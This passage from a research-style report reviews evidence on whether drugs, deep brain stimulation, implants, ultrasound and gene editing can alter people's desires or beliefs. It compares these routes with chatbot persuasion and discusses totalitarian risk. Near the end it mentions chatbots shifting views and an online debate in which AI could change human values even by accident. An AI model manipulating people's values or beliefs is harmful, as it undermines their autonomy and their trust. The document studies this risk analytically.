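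Asking a single question can also miss a problem that develops over dozens of messages. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, and suggests studying users over longer periods. Such monitoring could reveal a growing delusion or dependence, but a company would have to keep and analyse some of the most private conversations people have.

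## Drugs and electrodes that change what people want or believe

Some medical treatments use drugs or electrodes to change what people want without using words, whereas a chatbot has to work through words, which its user can reread, doubt or show to a friend. Doctors have followed patients on these treatments for years and can sometimes stop the drug or the current to see whether the change goes away, which researchers can't do with a conversation.

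### Parkinson's drugs and compulsive behaviour

In Parkinson's disease, brain cells that produce dopamine die. Nerve cells use dopamine to signal to each other, and without enough of it people become slow, stiff and shaky. Dopamine agonists treat these symptoms by activating the same receptors as dopamine, but they also act on the circuits that make food, sex or the chance of winning money seem worth pursuing. According to *Advances in the Therapeutic Use of Non-Ergot Dopamine Agonists*, drugs that act on the D3 receptor, which is common in those circuits, carry a comparatively high risk of compulsive behaviour.

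Some patients on dopamine agonists start to gamble, shop, overeat or seek sex compulsively. The German Society of Neurology's guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, defines an impulse control disorder as a failure to resist an impulse or drive to do something harmful to oneself or others. It reports that the largest survey, DOMINION, found such disorders in 14% of more than 3,000 patients.

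That figure doesn't show that the drugs are responsible, so comparisons matter more. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* compares Spanish patients with people who don't have Parkinson's. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) compares patients in Luxembourg who took agonists with patients who didn't. The table also includes ICARUS, a two-year study discussed in *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson’s disease*; a European survey, *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*; and a French study that the German guideline cites.

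| Study | People counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 179 people without Parkinson's | 1.6% |
| Spain | 613 patients | 12.7% |
| Luxembourg | 217 patients not taking agonists | 6.9% |
| Luxembourg | 253 patients taking agonists | 15.4% |
| ICARUS | Patients affected at any one time | 26.5% to 29.3% |
| PRISM | Patients reporting any such behaviour | About 45% |
| France | Patients on agonists, new cases over five years | 46% |

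The rates differ so much partly because the studies counted different things. PRISM included excessive hobbies and overuse of Parkinson's medicines, and its figures for single behaviours are much lower: 15.1% for compulsive shopping, 11.7% for hypersexuality and 4.2% for gambling. The French figure includes everyone who developed a problem over five years, even if it later went away.

Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems. In the Luxembourg study, the gap between users and non-users was 8.5 percentage points, or about one extra case for every 12 people on an agonist. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since treatment was not randomly assigned. But age at diagnosis made little difference to the result, and in the Spanish one the risk rose with the dose, as expected if the drugs are the cause.

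Doctors usually respond by reducing the dose, which *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease* describes as usually helpful. In PRISM, most of the behaviours were also less common among people who had stopped taking agonists than among those still on them. But good figures on recovery are scarce. Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018) followed 148 Japanese patients for two years in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, and could find only four earlier reports of how many people recover. Stopping an agonist can also cause a withdrawal syndrome. And recovery doesn't undo the harm the behaviours have caused, which Gatto and Aldinio (2019), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, describe as financially, legally and socially devastating in some cases.

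The same kind of drug leads one patient to slot machines and another to online shopping, so the drug can't be selecting the behaviour. In the Spanish study, affected patients were more likely to have a history of similar problems, or to have had an impulsive personality before they became ill. The agonist seems to strengthen an attraction, while the patient's history and opportunities determine what she is attracted to.

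### The patient who came to love Johnny Cash

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in a chosen region of the brain and connect them to a stimulator in the chest, which delivers a low current. Doctors use the treatment for Parkinson's disease and epilepsy, and experimentally for psychiatric conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder.

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes "Mr. B.", a patient in Amsterdam who had had OCD for 46 years. In 2006, surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Within six months his OCD had gone from extremely severe to mild, and he felt so confident that he started to call himself "Mr. B. II".

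Mr. B. had never cared much about music. For decades he had listened to Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he listened almost exclusively to Cash, bought all his CDs and DVDs, and did not tire of them for years. But whenever the stimulator's battery ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

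This switching back and forth is the best evidence that the current caused the change, but it comes from only one man. His doctors did not test which songs he preferred when the stimulator was off without his knowledge, and losing stimulation could have affected his mood as well as his taste.

Mantione and colleagues consider whether the nucleus accumbens might encode musical preferences, or whether the stimulation might have changed how it works with brain regions that process rhythm and tone. They also consider that Mr. B. might have liked Cash because the songs suited his new confidence. When he listened, he felt like the hero of a film. The researchers doubt that Cash was a new obsession, because the music gave him pleasure and he felt no anxiety when he couldn't listen to it.

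A general increase in how rewarding he found music, plus the chance of hearing Johnny Cash on the radio, can't fully explain the patient's new preference, because the current should then have made the Rolling Stones more rewarding too. Still, nobody chose Johnny Cash for him, and nothing in the report suggests that his doctors could have adjusted the settings to make him prefer Elvis.

Stimulation of the same region can also weaken a desire. In *Aberrant impulse control circuitry in obesity*, researchers stimulated part of the nucleus accumbens in a woman who had episodes of uncontrolled eating. The episodes she reported fell from an average of 12 a week to five a week after 12 weeks of stimulation. She was the only participant and reported her own eating, so some of the improvement could have come from her expectations.

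### The dispute over changes in personality

Other patients have reported unwanted changes. In *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, Pugh (2020) mentions Parkinson's patients who became hypersexual or apathetic. According to *Losing Meaning*, some patients felt alienated or "like a robot".

Nobody knows how common such changes are. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues questioned whether ethicists had enough evidence to claim that stimulation changes personality, and called for better trials. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, accept that claims should match the evidence, but argue that the proposed trials might not show whether stimulation changes personality directly. Suppose stimulation stops a tremor that a man has had for ten years, and he takes up dancing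 and leaves his wife. A trial could show that people with stimulation do such things more often, but not whether the stimulation changed what he wanted or only what he could do.

Average scores on personality tests could also hide the effect if stimulation makes some patients more impulsive and others more apathetic. When the operation works, doctors can often lower the dose of dopamine drugs, and the lower dose might itself explain some cases of apathy. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* that the field lacks randomised trials, which would help with some of these problems.

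In psychiatry, changing the person may be the purpose of treatment. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that suppressing obsessive thoughts lets patients act more in line with their own desires, and that many ethical worries are speculative. *Becoming more oneself?* reports interviews with 18 people who had the treatment for OCD, and its title also raises the possibility that treatment makes patients more themselves. But patients judge the result with brains that stimulation has already altered. Mr. B. was delighted with his changed self, Mr. B. II, and it would be strange to overrule him, but his delight doesn't show whether he would have approved of the change beforehand.

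The disagreement is about how often these changes happen and what they mean. Even if the changes are rare, cases like Mr. B.'s are reasonable evidence that an electric current can change what someone enjoys.

### Drugs people take in order to want less

People who take semaglutide often want their desires to change, whereas Mr. B. did not ask for a new taste in music and Parkinson's patients do not ask for an urge to gamble. Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that also acts in the brain. Doctors first used the drug to control blood sugar in diabetes, then found that people on it ate less.

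*Nutrition Strategies for Next‐Generation Incretin Therapies* summarises a trial in which 30 adults with obesity took semaglutide for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12. When they could eat as much as they liked, they ate 24% less over a day on semaglutide, and about 35% less at lunch. In a longer trial described in *New therapies for obesity*, people on semaglutide and a reduced-calorie diet lost 14.9% of their weight, and those on a placebo lost 2.4%.

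Ratings of appetite change less than these figures might suggest. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists and Weight Loss*, a critical review, finds the changes consistent but often small. In a two-year trial covered by *Beyond Weight Loss*, scores for hunger and fullness were better than on placebo only at week 20, but control over cravings was still better at week 104. A person on the drug may therefore feel about as hungry as before but find cravings easier to resist.

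The effect may not always last. *Central nervous system effects of GLP-1 receptor agonists* describes a patient who took tirzepatide, a related drug, and had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. In two other patients, a slow electrical rhythm there had grown stronger during periods of severe preoccupation with food. This pattern was absent in the tirzepatide patient for several months while the dose was rising, and the preoccupation eased. The pattern and the preoccupation then returned, although the patient was taking the maximum dose.

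The alcohol trials are more informative about desire, because the drug's original purpose was unrelated to drinking. In *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) gave 108 Danish patients with obesity weekly injections of semaglutide or salt water for 26 weeks. Both groups could have up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Patients wore blindfolds during the injections, and headphones so that they would not hear the semaglutide pen click.

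At the start, patients drank heavily (at least 60 grams of alcohol in a day for a man or 48 for a woman) on about 17 days in 30. By the end, this had fallen to about five days with semaglutide and nine with the placebo. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with the placebo, and the drug's estimated effect, adjusted for starting levels, was 13.7 points. (NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026) reports the 41.1-point drop as a 41.1% reduction, but relative to the starting level it was about 72%.) Craving fell by 9.2 points on a 30-point scale with semaglutide and by 6.1 with the placebo.

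Many patients could probably guess which treatment they were getting, since 57% of the semaglutide group had nausea, compared with 7% of the placebo group. People who believe they are on the real drug may report less drinking. But a blood marker of recent drinking also fell by about half in the semaglutide group. The marker did not change on average in the placebo group, although those patients also said they were drinking much less, so part of the improvement they reported may not have been real. The trial can't show how much the talking treatment achieved, because everyone was offered it.

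*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025) tested low doses of semaglutide on 48 people with the disorder who were neither seeking treatment nor trying to cut down. Over nine weeks, the drug reduced their craving and the number of drinks they had per drinking day, but not the number of drinking days. This suggests that semaglutide can weaken a desire in people who have no plan to resist it. *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (Hedrih, 2026) reports similarly mixed results from another placebo-controlled trial. Craving measured in the laboratory did not fall, but craving in daily life and the number of heavy drinking days did.

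It isn't clear how weight-loss drugs reduce drinking. The editorial *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* lists three possibilities: the drug makes alcohol less rewarding, weight loss somehow helps, or side effects put people off drinking. Klausen and colleagues think nausea is an unlikely explanation because it was mostly temporary.

On Nora Ammann's test of legitimate value change, taking semaglutide to drink less looks much like Daniel's effort to appreciate jazz, because the patient chooses the direction and can stop the injections. Her values may not change at all. If she already cared more about her health than about wine, the drug removes an urge that was getting in the way. Similarly, the Parkinson's patient who gambles away his savings may still value them. Impulse control disorders are defined as a failure to resist an impulse, which suggests a conflict between what he cares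 about and what he feels driven to do.

### Attempts to shift beliefs

Some experiments have tried to influence volunteers' beliefs by acting on the brain. The best known uses transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held over the scalp produces a rapidly changing magnetic field that raises or lowers activity in the part of the brain below.

*Posterior medial frontal cortex and threat-enhanced religious belief* (Holbrook, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2020) repeated and extended an experiment that Holbrook had published with other colleagues in 2016. The researchers targeted a region near the top and middle of the frontal lobes that helps people detect errors, conflicts and threats. In the 2016 experiment, participants wrote about their own death and then answered questions. Those in whom the researchers had made this region less active professed less religious belief and were less hostile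 to an immigrant who had criticised the United States.

The later experiment involved 96 students at the University of California, Merced. The researchers excluded devout believers and atheists, so all the students described themselves as moderate believers or unsure. Each student received forty seconds of pulses, which reduced activity for about an hour in either the frontal region or, as a control, a visual area. Half of the students then wrote about their own death and half about their morning routine. The table shows their average belief in God, angels and heaven on a scale from 1 to 8.

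| Writing task | Frontal region stimulated | Visual area stimulated |
|---|---|---|
| Own death | 4.32 | 5.59 |
| Morning routine | 4.39 | 4.54 |

Three of the four averages are nearly the same. There is only weak evidence for the natural interpretation, which is that thinking about death made students more religious and that stimulating the frontal region prevented this increase without weakening their existing belief. The rise from 4.54 to 5.59 was not statistically significant on the usual test. Nor was the key comparison, between the effect of stimulation after the death task and its effect after the routine one. A difference that large would appear by chance about one time in five.

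The effect on group hostility did not recur. This time the students read criticism of their university rather than their country, because many came from immigrant families and the original essay would not have worked. They may have cared less about the university. Holbrook and colleagues say a study with national criticism is needed to find out whether the 2016 result was a fluke. They also note that other researchers tried and failed to replicate the finding that reminders of death increase group prejudice.

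Psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin and LSD might change a person's worldview. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (2021), Timmermann and colleagues reported that users moved away from physicalism, the view that reality is fundamentally physical. They moved towards fatalism and towards panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of everything. An early study by Nayak and colleagues found that non-physicalist beliefs increased after a single psychedelic experience.

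A later study by Nayak and colleagues followed people over time and found little or no change. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* takes this as a sign that the problem may be less pressing than it first seemed, but still holds that such changes occur. One-time surveys have a weakness here, because people who already suspect that the universe is conscious may be more likely to try psychedelics. *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics* calls research on these changes scarce.

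If the early findings are right, psychedelics come closer than any other drug here to producing a particular belief, since many people's beliefs shifted in the same direction. They probably do this by causing an intense experience that people then try to explain. Brain injuries may work in a similar way. *The neural underpinning of religious beliefs* describes patients with penetrating head injuries. Those with damage to an upper, outer part of the frontal lobes reported more mystical experiences. However, neither a drug nor an injury supplies a creed, and nobody knows how to alter a psychedelic to make its users adopt a particular one.

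### Why no treatment installs a chosen belief

In each of these cases, the treatment changed how strongly a person wanted, enjoyed or feared something, but what they wanted or believed came from elsewhere, such as a casino, a radio station or a religious upbringing. *Musical Hallucinations in Chronic Pain* describes two patients, both experienced performers, who heard music that wasn't there when doctors electrically stimulated a brain region called the anterior cingulate. Two other patients in the same trial, neither with musical training, heard no music. Four people can't prove much, but the result fits the idea that stimulation can bring out what a brain already contains without adding anything new.

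Present tools are crude. Even a single electrode affects many cells at once. Magnetic stimulation is less precise still, and Holbrook and colleagues could not say which part of the stimulated frontal region mattered. Better devices could reduce this imprecision.

The way brains store beliefs is probably a harder obstacle. Mr. B.'s surgeons could find their target by measuring from landmarks that every brain has, because the reward circuit is in roughly the same place in everybody. The belief that a meat tax would spare 15 animals per household has no such standard location. Knowledge of that kind seems to depend on connections between many cells in different parts of the brain, and the pattern varies with each person's experience. The same cells also take part in other memories.

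To write this belief into the voter's brain, a device would first have to read how her brain represents meat, taxes and animals, then change the right connections without disturbing the others. Even then the belief might not last, because she could notice that she didn't know where she had learned it, or look up the number.

A device could in principle change what a person believes. Learning physically changes the connections in the brain, and a sufficiently advanced device could make the same changes. But finer electrodes would not be enough without a way to decode each person's beliefs, and that could take much longer to develop.

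Language avoids the problem because the listener's brain does the decoding. The chatbots in the large British study argued for positions on 707 issues and needed only a new instruction to switch between issues. No drug or electrode is nearly as flexible. But none of the conversations in the earlier experiments had an effect close to making someone eat a third less at lunch for weeks.

This limit offers less protection than it may seem to. A drug can do serious harm without teaching anyone a doctrine, as the gambling cases show, and a government that wanted a passive population would need apathy more than agreement. Someone could also combine a drug that makes an experience feel important with a chatbot that interprets the experience. In a first test, researchers could give volunteers either an approved drug that affects reward or a placebo, then have a chatbot argue for a harmless position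 assigned at random. If the argument persuaded the drug group more than the placebo group, or if the drug group still held the new view months after stopping the drug, the combination would be more concerning than either route alone.

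## What brain interfaces, ultrasound and gene editing would need to reach whole populations

To change a whole population's values by acting on people's brains, someone would have to know which brain activity to alter, alter it precisely enough, get the drug or device to millions of people, and make the effect last. They would also need people's consent or a way to act without being noticed.

Drugs have reached the most people. In a May 2024 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, about one adult in eight said they had taken a GLP-1 drug such as semaglutide. Most of them presumably wanted the effect, so consent was not an obstacle. However, no drug can instil a chosen value. Implants are more precise, but few people have one, and most of the newest implants don't alter brain activity.

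### Who has a brain implant in late 2026

Almost all brain-computer interfaces now in trials only record brain activity. The signals come from areas that control movement or speech, and software turns them into commands for a cursor, a speech synthesiser or a robotic glove. To change what someone wants, an implant would also have to stimulate brain cells.

Neuralink records brain activity through flexible threads that a robot inserts into the brain. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that in November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to begin its first pivotal trial, in people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. A company needs a pivotal trial before it can apply to sell a device.

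Chinese regulators approved NEO, a coin-sized brain implant that drives a robotic glove, in March, and surgeons in Shanghai implanted the first commercial one in July, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026). Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant* reports 36 procedures before approval. The American company Synchron threads its device through the jugular vein into a blood vessel in the brain, which avoids opening the skull. But it has paused trials of its second version because of a cable problem, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026).

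Precision Neuroscience (2026), whose electrodes lie on the surface of the brain, and Paradromics (2026), which aims to restore speech, have published figures for their own devices. Two newer implants are meant to stimulate the brain. Motif Neurotech has FDA permission to test one for depression, and Neuralink is developing the other, Blindsight, for blind people. Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026) says the company had not reported implanting Blindsight in anyone by November. The last row of the table is for comparison and uses a figure from Breindl's *Deep brain stimulation from the shallows* (2026).

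| Device | People implanted | Reads or stimulates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | More than 30 | Reads | Pivotal trial for people with ALS |
| NEO | 36 before approval | Reads | Approved in China for paralysed hands |
| Synchron Stentrode | 10 with the first version | Reads | Trial of the second version paused |
| Precision Layer 7 | Almost 100 | Reads | FDA has cleared the electrodes; long-term study still to come |
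| Paradromics Connexus | First long-term implant in June 2026 | Reads | Early trial |
| Motif DOT | About 10 planned | Stimulates | Early trial for depression |
| Neuralink Blindsight | None reported | Stimulates | Results from monkeys only |
| Deep brain stimulators | More than 100,000 with Parkinson's disease | Stimulates | Established treatment |

The number of people with brain interfaces depends on what one counts. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites one review that found 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and a broader one that found 214. Far more people have deep brain stimulators. So the implants that can alter motivation are the ones surgeons already know how to provide in large numbers, although they use them to treat disease.

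### Why a flash of light is easier to write than a value

Blindsight, Neuralink's visual implant, writes to a part of the brain that is well understood. A camera on a pair of glasses records the scene, and the implant turns it into electrical pulses in the visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that processes sight. Neighbouring points there correspond to neighbouring points in a person's view, so engineers know roughly where to stimulate to produce a flash on the left. Even so, NDTV's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Device Helps Monkey See Something That's Not There* reports that a monkey looked towards the artificial image only about two-thirds of the time or slightly more. Musk expects the first version's picture quality to be comparable to Atari graphics.

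Nobody has a comparable map for honesty or loyalty. Companies could try to build one by recording from many brains, but present implants record very little of each. According to Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Aleph is developing a rival technology, so it has a reason to stress this, but the figure is plausible for a brain with some 86 billion nerve cells. Such a map might also not work for new people. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a systematic review, lists generalising from one person to another as an unsolved problem even for movements, which are much simpler than values.

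Mood is an easier target than a particular value, because stimulating a few known brain regions may be enough to change it. In November 2026, a team at Zhejiang University announced results for a brain implant that adjusts its stimulation to the patient's brain activity. According to Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026), five of six patients with treatment-resistant depression went into remission. The team had not published a paper, and the trial had no control group. Depression often improves temporarily on its own, and the hope raised by an operation can also improve mood, so results from six patients can't show how much of the recovery came from the stimulation.

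### Reaching millions of people and keeping the effect

A rich state could probably afford the surgery to give brain implants to 50 million people, slightly fewer than the number of adults in Britain, over ten years, though the programme would be enormous. Synchron's operation took a median of 20 minutes in an early trial, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*, and Motif expects its blueberry-sized implant, which sits in the skull bone, to take about as long. If each surgical team did ten such operations a day for 250 days a year, the country would need 2,000 teams.

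The harm to patients would be harder to accept. Xing and colleagues report that BrainGate, a long-running American research programme, recorded six serious device-related events among 14 people over 12,203 days, or about one for every five and a half years of use. At that rate, a million people would have about 180,000 serious events a year. Newer wireless devices should do better, because BrainGate's implants had a plug through the skin that caused many of the milder problems, and its participants were already severely ill. Six events are too few to estimate how much better, but even a tenth of the rate would mean about 18,000 serious events a year, which a government would have trouble hiding.

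The evidence on durability is more encouraging for anyone who wants to build such devices. Five people used implants for between two and ten years to produce sensations of touch, and the implant still worked in the person who had used one longest. The current needed to produce the sensations rose over time. Xing and colleagues also describe a woman who relied on a different implant for years to start conversations, but could no longer control it reliably after seven and a half years. Sustaining an effect across a population would therefore require decades of maintenance and replacement.

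Forecasts of rapid growth have been too high so far. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* reports that in July 2024 Musk predicted about 1,000 Neuralink patients by 2026. The company had 12 patients in September 2025 and a little over 30 in November 2026, so the number doubled roughly every 11 months. If that pace continued, Neuralink would reach 50 million people in about 18 years. Growth from such a small base is a poor guide to growth at the scale of millions, but the calculation shows that a slow start doesn't rule out wide use within a working lifetime.

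People would most likely adopt brain implants by choice. Musk's long-term aim is to speed up communication for everyone, and a healthy person might buy an implant for that reason, as she would buy a phone. If the device could stimulate as well as record, its maker could start influencing her without a second operation, perhaps through a software update. Her consent to the surgery would not cover that influence. The maker of an implant that can only record could learn a good deal about her but couldn't change her brain activity directly.

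### Ultrasound and interfaces without surgery

Ultrasound passes through the skull, so it could in principle reach deep parts of the brain without surgery. Since 2016, the FDA has allowed doctors to use high-power ultrasound to treat essential tremor, a disorder that makes the hands shake. They focus many beams on one small spot in the brain and destroy it with heat. Low-power ultrasound changes the activity of brain cells without killing them, but this use is still experimental, and the effects often fade within hours.

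One small study suggests they can last longer. Ali Rezai and colleagues at West Virginia University aimed low-power ultrasound at the nucleus accumbens, the same reward region as in Mr. B.'s case, in eight people with severe opioid addiction. Their cravings were much weaker three months after a single 20-minute session. But the study had no control group, and people who volunteer for an experimental brain treatment are likely to be unusually determined to stop using opioids.

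Most of the new companies want to use ultrasound to read brain activity. Aleph has published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the skull. Active brain cells draw more blood, so a sequence of such images could show which areas are active. But blood flow lags behind cell activity by several seconds, and images of blood vessels are still far from a record of a person's thoughts. Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million for an approach similar to Aleph's, according to *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026).

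Merge Labs is more ambitious. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company, which emerged in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). It plans to connect with brain cells using molecules instead of electrodes, to both send and receive information, and to make the technology available to anyone. It says it is thinking "in decades rather than years".

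Merge has not explained how the molecules would get into the brain. One of its founders, Mikhail Shapiro of the California Institute of Technology, is known for giving cells genes that make them visible to ultrasound. If Merge uses this method, its customers would avoid surgery but might need a gene therapy that reaches the brain. Testing one in healthy people would be slow, but it would be easier to give to millions than an implant, since an injection doesn't require a neurosurgeon.

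### Embryo selection and gene editing

Genetic methods would work on people who haven't been born yet. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a group that comes from differences in their genes. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing identical twins with non-identical twins, who share only about half of the DNA that varies between people. *Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits based on fifty years of twin studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) found an average of 49% across all the traits that twin researchers had measured. But heritability depends on the group. It would be higher in a country where the state gave every child the same upbringing, because upbringing would no longer add to the differences between people.

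A trait can be heritable without anyone knowing how to alter it. Thousands of DNA variants affect most behavioural traits, each by a tiny amount, and a polygenic score adds up their estimated effects. Karlsson Linnér, Biroli and colleagues (2019) used data on more than a million people to build such a score for willingness to take risks. It accounted for about 1.6% of the differences between people in that willingness.

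Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can choose among embryos by their scores. If they picked the highest of ten for risk-taking, the expected gain would be 1.54 × √(0.016 ÷ 2), or about 0.14 SD, because the best of ten is on average 1.54 SD above the mean and scores have half as much variance among siblings as in the population. That is less than half the shift from the single open conversation in Kalla's experiment, but it would probably last, whereas the conversation's effect would fade.

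A perfect genetic score for a trait with a heritability of 49% would raise the gain from embryo selection to about 0.76 SD, and a government could increase it further by requiring selection for several generations. Even if every child from next year onwards came from a selected embryo, it would take about 50 years for such people to make up half the adult population, assuming steady births and adults living to 80. IVF now accounts for only about one American birth in 40.

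Editing embryos could in theory change traits more than selecting among them, but safely changing thousands of variants is far beyond current methods. A few rare variants, however, have large effects on their own. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, feels almost no pain and very little anxiety, apparently because of an unusual deletion near a gene called FAAH. Someone might try to copy that deletion to produce an effect that persuasion could not. A dictator might not want to, though, because people who feel little fear are harder to intimidate.

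In the one well-documented attempt to produce edited babies, He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. Editing adults is legal for some diseases. In a sickle cell treatment that the FDA approved in 2023, doctors remove blood-forming cells, edit them and put them back. They can't do that with a brain, so an editor would have to get past the barrier that keeps most large molecules out of the brain, then reach a large share of the right cells.

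### What AI could speed up, and what would still take time

The table shows how far each technology has got on the five steps.

| Technology | Knowing what to alter | Precision | Reaching millions | Lasting effect | Consent or secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Craving, mood and drive, not particular views | Low | Already happens | Usually needs repeated doses | Many people want them |
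| Stimulating implants | A few targets for movement, mood and sensation | Small regions | One operation each | Years, with maintenance | Operation is obvious; a software change may not be |
| Low-power ultrasound | Much the same targets | A few millimetres | Needs a machine and trained staff | Hours, perhaps months | Hard to hide |
| Embryo selection | Weak scores | Changes the odds only | Needs IVF | Lifelong | Parents choose |
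| Embryo editing | A few rare variants | High for one change, poor for thousands | Needs IVF | Lifelong, and inherited | Parents choose |

AI is most likely to help researchers learn what to alter. Aleph describes software that uses a brain scan to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at, which would have been very difficult without modern AI. OpenAI says it will work with Merge on models for scientific research. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that once sufficiently powerful AI exists, biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, and he expected neuroscience to benefit in the same way. His company sells AI, but the essay is a serious attempt to work out what slows research down.

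The time saved depends on how much of the work AI can do. Suppose, for illustration, that a new brain drug takes five years in the laboratory and seven in trials and review. If AI made the laboratory work ten times faster, the total would fall from 12 years to seven and a half. Insilico Medicine's drug for a lung disease followed this pattern. The company says it used AI to get from a target to a drug candidate in about 18 months, but results from a trial of 71 patients were published roughly four years after that, and larger trials still had to follow.

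Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. They would need less time to show that a drug with a large effect works. That seems right for effects that appear quickly, but a large effect helps much less in finding out whether a change in someone's values will last ten years, because researchers would have to follow people for that long. Even a government willing to experiment on prisoners without approval would have to wait.

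Hardware is another limit, though software can sometimes compensate for it. When several threads slipped out of the brain of Neuralink's first patient, the company restored his cursor control by changing its algorithm. But a faulty cable delayed Synchron's trial until engineers made a better one. AI might design such a cable sooner, but a factory would still have to build it and surgeons would still have to implant it.

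### Whether a dictatorship would need any of this

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, an influential chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan described how technology could make tyranny permanent. He argued that totalitarian regimes are vulnerable when their leader dies. The Soviet Union became less brutal after Stalin, and China after Mao, because the next leaders were less willing to use terror. The example of freer countries also weakened these regimes. Under a world government there would be no freer countries, and new technology could make succession less of a threat, for instance if medicine kept a leader alive for much longer or genetic tests let a regime screen out people likely to rebel.

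Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising in the next thousand years and lasting for another thousand. He lowered the figure to 3% if parents could use cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality as they wished, and raised it to 10% if governments heavily regulated the screening. Nobody could defend these exact numbers, but it makes sense that the risk would be higher under heavy regulation, because parents want different things for their children and a single ministry could push every family in the same direction.

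*A New X-Risk Factor: Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Rafferty, 2020) extends the argument to implants. A state that could read people's thoughts might discover dissent before anyone acted on it, and one that could also stimulate their brains might remove the wish to dissent. Neither ability exists yet, and present devices show that the second is much further off.

One objection is that dictators have stayed in power without such tools. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice and kept its system for more than 75 years with schooling, censorship, informers and prison camps. These methods are cheaper than implants. At an optimistic $20,000 each, implants for 50 million adults would cost $1 trillion before maintenance. AI makes the older methods cheaper still, because a model can read everyone's messages without a large staff of censors, and a state-approved chatbot can answer every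 schoolchild's questions.

But censorship and fear mostly control what people say. The economist Timur Kuran has argued that citizens of repressive states often hide their real opinions, so a regime can look secure and then collapse within weeks once people see how many others agree with them. He used this to explain why almost nobody predicted the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe. A method that changed what people privately wanted would remove this weakness, which would make it very valuable to a ruler even if it cost far more than censorship.

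A ruler might also need to treat only the generals, guards and officials who could overthrow him, perhaps a few thousand people. Surgeons have already implanted deep brain stimulators in many more people than that. But there is no known target in the brain that produces loyalty, and the operation might turn his generals against him.

Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with mental illness, confined them in hospitals and forced them to take antipsychotic drugs. The treatment punished people and left many of them unable to work or protest, but there is little sign that it made them believe in the Soviet system. A government could repeat this today with better drugs, on prisoners or anyone else it already holds, without waiting for any scientific advance by companies like Neuralink or Merge.

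## Two scenarios of large-scale value change under advanced AI

Human values could change on a large scale even if no dictator set out to change them. The AI safety writers Wei Dai and Roger Dearnaley have each described how this might happen in a world where AI is far more capable than today's and mostly does what people want. In Wei Dai's scenario, published in 2018, words and new circumstances are enough to corrupt people's values. In Dearnaley's, biotechnology lets people edit human nature with AI's help.

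Participants in an online discussion, *Is friendly AI trivial if the AI cannot rewire human values*, debated whether AI would need to alter brains to do harm. The original poster imagined an AI in today's society and asked whether it would behave badly at once or would first need to invent new technology. One participant replied that even an AI well below human level could change people's values by accident, because people are easy to influence. Rising wealth, better medicine and targeted advertising may already do so. Another participant pointed to the founders of religions. The original poster answered that religions have also met much defiance.

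### Human judgement in unfamiliar conditions

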